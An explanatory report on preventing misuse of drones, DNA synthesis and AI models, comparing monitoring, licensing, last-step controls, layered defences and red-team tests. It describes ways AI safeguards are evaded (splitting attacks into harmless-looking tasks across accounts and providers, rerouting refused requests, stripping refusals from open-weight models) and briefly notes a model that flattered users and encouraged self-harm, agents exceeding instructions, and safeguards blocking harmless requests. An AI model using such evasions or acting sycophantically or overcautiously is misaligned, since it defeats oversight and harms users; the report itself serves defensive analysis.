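The second review helps this much only if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the detector flags virologists because they write about dangerous viruses, and the reviewer reads the same messages and worries about the same words. The reviewer might then keep 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, leaving about 1,000 innocent people under suspicion. Checking the person's employer, payment details and links to other accounts would be more useful than rereading the messages.

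A provider can avoid the staff costs by blocking flagged requests automatically, but this also blocks some honest users. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, users complained that its safeguards were blocking harmless requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

### Monitoring without reading the customer's data

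In the example, human reviewers would read the conversations of about 5,000 innocent people to find 9 harmful accounts. The provider would also have to keep everyone's conversations long enough to find patterns in them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic checked each request and then discarded it.

Such a check can miss an attack whose steps look harmless individually. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. To detect such patterns, Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026 for business customers using its most capable models. Its consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

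Many regulated companies found the new rule hard to accept. Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 of them and describes it in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a public beta opened on 23 November.

Conversations stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read them. An automated system analyses recent traffic for patterns such as an attempted cyberattack or a stolen login. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains none of the prompts or answers. The customer's security team then reads the relevant conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

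This is close to the "filterability" that Daley wanted for inspections of computing clusters, because it separates the evidence of misuse from everything else. It works well for a bank worried about a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions, since the bank also wants to find the problem. But as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. At the 0.5% rate used above, a bank with 20,000 users would get about 100 false alarms and spend about 50 hours on first reviews.

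The arrangement is much weaker when the customer itself can't be trusted. The chikungunya request came through a platform that sold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists and used a zero-retention service to hide what they wrote. If a platform like that received the alerts, it would be investigating its own paying customers and could report that nothing was wrong. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which customers are eligible.

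OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without requiring the company to keep customers' data. A signal sent to the provider is harder for a dishonest customer to hide, but the provider may learn too little from it to determine what happened.

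### Projects spread over several accounts

A monitor can recognise a pattern only if it covers enough of the activity. The Yemeni group split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. An Iranian operator who built spyware used free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less well when the operator divided the work into small web-development tasks.

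A provider can link accounts that share a payment card, an internet connection or a distinctive piece of code. Linking the parts of a project is harder when the rest of it is on another company's system. The developers of the chikungunya platform added software that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. The researcher planning attacks on air defences used Claude but also ran another model on an internal network, where no provider could monitor it.

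Suppose a provider would recognise a harmful project 90% of the time if it saw the whole project, but only 20% of the time if it saw a third. If someone divides the project among three providers and each decides independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one will notice (1 − 0.8³). A provider that notices may still not understand what the whole project is for.

Sharing information can restore some of the lost pattern. Anthropic says it passed findings to other AI companies and to governments. The US policy on DNA orders could do this more systematically, because flagged orders from different suppliers will go to federal authorities. AI providers could share account details and technical clues without exchanging whole conversations. But a false alarm at one company could then lead all of them to block an innocent user.

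### When detection comes too late

Monitoring prevents a harm only if someone can detect the danger, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. If a prison's receiver picks up a drone one kilometre away and the drone flies at 15 metres a second, the guards have about 67 seconds before it arrives. They might get prisoners indoors, but they don't have time to find out who the pilot is.

Some cyberattacks also happen too quickly for a human reviewer to stop. In one case in Anthropic's report, criminals went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An analyst who opened the alert the next morning could help the company recover but couldn't stop the theft. In another case, attackers used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, long enough for monitoring to have prevented much of the damage.

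A weapons project may take months, which gives a provider more time, but a ban can't undo work the model has already done. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that ran without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system ran on the customer's own computers with a different model, so the ban stopped only further design work.

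Banned users can also come back. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days. Suppose a criminal attacks one company a week, and monitoring leads to a ban after the third attack. If the ban holds, it prevents 49 attacks over the rest of the year. If the criminal loses only a week before opening a new account, and each new account is also banned after three attacks, the bans prevent only about a quarter of the attacks. Someone who plans a single attack loses nothing from a ban afterwards, although the provider's records may help the police find him.

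## Choosing and combining the controls

Monitoring can catch people who work slowly, but a licence or a control on the last step has to stop someone who plans a single quick attack. The table compares these three kinds of control for drones, biology and AI agents.

| System | Control | What it observes | Who runs it | Acts before the harm? | Cost to legitimate users | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
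| Drone | Release lock or geofence | Position, sometimes weight | Manufacturer | Yes | Blocked flights where the map is wrong | Altered software, an added hook |
| Drone | Operator's certificate | Skill, land, stated work | Aviation regulator | Yes, if a supplier asks to see it | Tests and record-keeping | Flying without one |
| Drone | Remote ID | Identity and position | Police, guards with receivers | Rarely | Strangers can find the pilot | A silent or false transmitter |
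| Biology | DNA order screening | Sequence and customer | DNA supplier | Yes | Delays to flagged orders | Careless suppliers, split orders, old synthesizers |
| Biology | Laboratory registration, verified access to models | Background, employer, stated work | Government or AI developer | Yes | Exclusion of people without an institution | False identity, a dishonest insider |
| Biology | Review of orders and model use | Patterns over weeks or months | Suppliers, AI developers, police | Often | Less confidentiality | Work spread over several companies |
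| AI agent | Permission check on each action | Command, target, amount | Whoever runs the agent | Yes | Interruptions, some wrongly blocked actions | Running an agent without the check |
| AI agent | Trusted access | Identity, employer, stated purpose | AI developer | Yes | Exclusion of independent researchers | Resold accounts, a dishonest licensee |
| AI agent | Usage monitoring | Patterns across sessions | AI developer or its customer | Only if the attack is slow | Stored conversations, false alarms | Fast attacks, several providers |

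Many of these controls work much better against mistakes than against deliberate misuse, so anyone choosing one should first decide whether the likely culprit is a careless user, a misbehaving agent or a criminal.

### Rules for choosing

A control on the last step is the best choice when only a few suppliers hold that step and an attacker needs them. DNA synthesis comes closest to meeting both conditions. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of Sentinel Bio, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the EU. The writers and their partners also assessed more than 200 other possible intervention points, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising.

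Most of those suppliers have to take part, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Suppose suppliers that screen stop 90% of dangerous orders. Half the attackers they stop give up or get arrested, and the rest try another supplier at random. If c is the share of suppliers that screen, then:

Chance of getting the DNA = (1 − 0.9c) ÷ (1 − 0.45c)

The top line is the chance of success with one order. The bottom line allows for further attempts, since an attacker fails and tries again with probability 0.45c. The attacker gets the DNA 90% of the time if a fifth of suppliers screen, 71% if half do and 44% if four-fifths do. In IFP's more detailed model, too, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60%. Reporting matters as much as refusal, because in the simple version every attacker would eventually succeed if suppliers didn't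 report those they refused and no attacker gave up. This would happen even if every supplier screened, since screening misses one dangerous order in ten.

The formula assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. The new US policy on DNA orders may lose this advantage, because federal grant recipients will need to know which suppliers are certified, and attackers will probably be able to find out too. A law covering every supplier would avoid the problem.

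DNA synthesis may also become harder to control. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces of DNA as make whole genes. Monrad and colleagues say that gene-length screening is insufficient on its own because of new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces. According to Wang, Kevin Esvelt worries that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them.

Licensing suits an action that is lawful for some people and a crime for others, such as attacking a hospital's network, which is a crime unless the hospital consents. It works only if someone independent can confirm which case applies. The hospital can confirm that it gave a security tester permission, but nobody can confirm a hobbyist's claim that he just wants to learn.

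Monitoring is the right main control when harm builds slowly and someone can stop it partway. It is fast enough if the developer can respond before the risk becomes too high, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) Their hypothetical AI developer promises to repair failing safeguards, or restrict access, within a month. When they simulated a method of defeating all the safeguards suddenly becoming public, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a month was fast enough. But their inputs were illustrative, and they accept that a month would be too slow if an attacker could do great harm within days.

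Restricting the capability itself is the remaining option when many people can take the last step, licensing cannot separate dangerous users from benign ones, and the harm could be very large and come too quickly to interrupt. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons, which states try to keep from spreading because warheads are so hard to defend against and threatening to retaliate risks escalation. They add that very large harms justify spending more on designing a precise restriction.

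The crop-spraying drone fits these rules badly. Its owner controls the release, which takes seconds, and a certificate doesn't stop anyone from flying without one. Yet the possible harm probably isn't large enough to justify banning drones that can lift a tank of liquid, which would hurt a great many farmers. The analyst should then look for another step in the chain to control. For the most hazardous pesticides, it is better to control the sale of the chemical, because the dealer can ask for a licence and refuse to sell.

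### Adding up the layers

Suppose an attacker must get help from a restricted biology model and then order DNA. He gets through the model's licensing with probability 0.2, past the DNA supplier with probability 0.3, and finishes before monitoring catches him with probability 0.5. If the three controls fail independently, he succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for any number of layers, and notes that the result needs correcting if the layers don't fail independently.

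Now suppose that in one case in ten the attacker has a false identity good enough to convince both the licensing office and the DNA supplier. Only monitoring can stop him then. In the other nine cases, the original figures apply:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.05 + 0.027 = 0.077

His chance of success is now more than two and a half times as high, and improving the licensing check in the ordinary cases doesn't help much.

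| Change to the scheme | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| The false identity works half as often | 5.4% |
| Licensing stops everyone without the false identity | 5.0% |
| Monitoring misses half as many attackers | 3.9% |

Monitoring gives the best result here because it tracks what the attacker does, which a false identity doesn't change. But a detection counts in the calculation only if someone acts on it in time. If the attacker always finished before anyone acted, his chance of success would be 15.4%.

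Testing each control separately also makes the protection look better than it is. Licensing would let through 28% of attackers (the 10% with a false identity, plus a fifth of the rest), the DNA supplier 37% and monitoring 50%. Multiplying those figures gives 5.2%, but the true figure is about one and a half times that.

Adding independent layers helps a lot. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that a few more defences, or slightly better ones, might offset an exponential increase in the number of independent attackers. In the example, a fourth check that stopped nine in ten attackers would cut the chance of success from 7.7% to about 0.8%. If that check also accepted the false identity, the chance would fall only to 5.3%.

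Attackers can often try again, too. If each attempt has a 7.7% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 55% of the time. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly found that sophisticated attackers get past AI safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. A scheme therefore needs a way to stop someone who has failed once from starting afresh.

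Each layer also adds false alarms. If licensing wrongly rejects 5% of honest people, the last-step check 1% and monitoring 0.5%, about 6.4% of honest people will be stopped by at least one layer, again assuming the layers' errors are independent.

### Shared weaknesses

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how one false document defeated two controls. In the United States, anyone who wants dangerous radioactive material needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state, and the seller has to check it. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO's investigators set up five shell companies with websites and used images they found online to forge licences. Two sellers accepted the forgeries and shipped material that could be used in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The investigators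 refused delivery. A third order failed because someone recognised the licence as a fake.

The licence and the seller's check both relied on the same piece of paper, so they weren't separate layers. GAO recommended that sellers confirm these licences directly with the regulator, which would make the check independent of the paper. In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners announced that they couldn't reach a decision on a draft rule requiring this, and by March 2026 they had taken no further action.

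IFP's proposal for biology could create a similar weakness. Researchers would prove their legitimacy once, then use the same credential with every DNA supplier and AI company. This would save much repeated work and make it easier to notice one person placing suspicious orders with several companies. But a forged or stolen credential would also work with every company. The scheme would be safer if each company also checked one fact for itself, such as whether the delivery address belonged to the laboratory.

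Layers can share a weakness even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 1,119 sample actions by AI agents, 560 of which a check should have blocked. The checks were a set of fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and four AI models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Each one's misses | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
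|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The fixed rules were less accurate than the second judge but much more useful as an addition, because they missed different actions. Yang also added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A company that buys the check with the best individual score could therefore pay for one that adds little to its existing checks.

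The samples didn't include an attacker who had studied the checks, so the rules and judges may not remain nearly independent under a deliberate attack. The rules also missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a set from unfamiliar settings. But the overlap between judges fits older evidence from ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

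Clymer and colleagues add up the attacker's time instead of multiplying probabilities. One red team tries to get a model to answer a set of harmful requests. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, the tester keeps it but receives a time penalty. A separate red team works out how large the penalty should be by finding out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The total is:

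Attacker's time = requests ÷ requests per day + time spent evading safeguards

If an attack needs 200 requests at 10 a day, it takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds a quarter of a day per request, the attack takes 70 days. If half of would-be attackers would spend 20 days and a tenth would spend 70, the safeguards cut the number who finish by 80%.

This handles repeated attempts more naturally than a single pass rate does. But if one person publishes a way around the safeguards, everyone else can use it, so all the estimates can become wrong at once. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer pay rewards for such methods, and even buy them on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur might pay. Sales of verified accounts would also make the estimates wrong, since buyers could replace a banned account in minutes.

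### Open-weight models and hardware that people own

Publishing a model's weights removes most of its developer's controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that users can trivially disable any filter outside the model, and that the developer can't monitor users centrally or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The download includes the model's trained refusals, but users can remove them with further training, as people have already done to thousands of open-weight text models.

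In the example, an attacker who downloads an equally good biology model no longer has to pass licensing or avoid monitoring. He only has to get past the DNA supplier, so his chance of success rises from 3% to 30%, or from 7.7% to 37% if the false identity still works on the supplier one time in ten. The attacker may not have to accept a much worse model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

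Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer planning to publish a model's weights should be concerned at a lower level of dangerous capability. This is right, since a developer can't count on safeguards that users can delete. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops large models, so it isn't simply an argument against openness. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out that defenders can run open-weight models on their own machines, which matters to a hospital that can't send its data to an outside company.

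Before release, the developer can still offer the model through its own servers to see how people misuse it, and can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that the effect of leaving material out seems to last when developers filter out a whole field of science, but not when they target a narrow topic or try to make a model politer. Nobody yet knows how well filtering works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge, so restricting capabilities is more promising for an open-weight biology model than for one that writes code.

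After a model is released, the remaining controls belong to other people. DNA suppliers can still refuse orders, banks can stop payments, and server owners can fix flaws in their systems. The largest models also need a lot of computing power, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Some of those groups will rent the hardware, which gives cloud companies a chance to check them.

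A drone or DNA synthesizer that someone owns outright causes similar trouble, but it can't be copied as easily as a model. A government that bought back 4,000 of 5,000 old synthesizers would remove most of the supply, while deleting the same share of a model's copies would achieve almost nothing because the rest could be copied again. IFP says it is far easier to build screening into synthesizers now than to add it to thousands of machines later.

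### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer should first write down which attacker and which harm the scheme is meant to stop. The red team should be separate from the people who built the controls because, as Shah and colleagues note, builders may share a safeguard's blind spots. Clymer and colleagues propose paying the testers well for succeeding and making sure they own no shares in the company. The team can then run these tests with the authorities' permission, using safe substitutes for anything dangerous.

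1. Take false identities through the whole scheme, and send the applicants that licensing rejects to the last step as well. In the example, 28 of 100 fake applicants would get a licence, and about 15 of those would also get past the DNA supplier. If the checks were independent, the number would be about 10. A gap that small could be luck, so several hundred applicants would be better.

2. Split the harmful action into parts. In an earlier covert test, GAO obtained a genuine licence for one of three fictitious companies, then secured promises from sellers that added up to a more dangerous quantity than any single order. The same test works for pieces of DNA from several suppliers or an attack divided among several AI accounts.

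3. Let the team keep the drone, the synthesizer or a copy of the model. Record how long it takes to remove the control, and whether other people could repeat the method by downloading a file.

4. Change the purpose after approval. A licensed security tester could add a server that the client doesn't own, on an isolated network. The reviewer measures the time until somebody stops the tester, including any weekend when nobody reads the alerts, and compares it with the time a real attack would take.

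5. Try to get the same result without touching the scheme at all. If the team can use an uncovered supplier or an open-weight model, the scheme may have very little effect on attackers, however well it performs in the other tests.

6. Send honest applicants through as well, including a student, a new company and someone working alone. Count those who give up as well as those who get a refusal, since a person who abandons an application after six weeks has lost access too.

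The reviewer should publish the overall results but withhold the names of suppliers that failed until they have fixed the problem, so that attackers don't learn where to order. The tests also need repeating. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working for as long as the model is available, and let it search the internet and black markets for new methods, as real attackers do.
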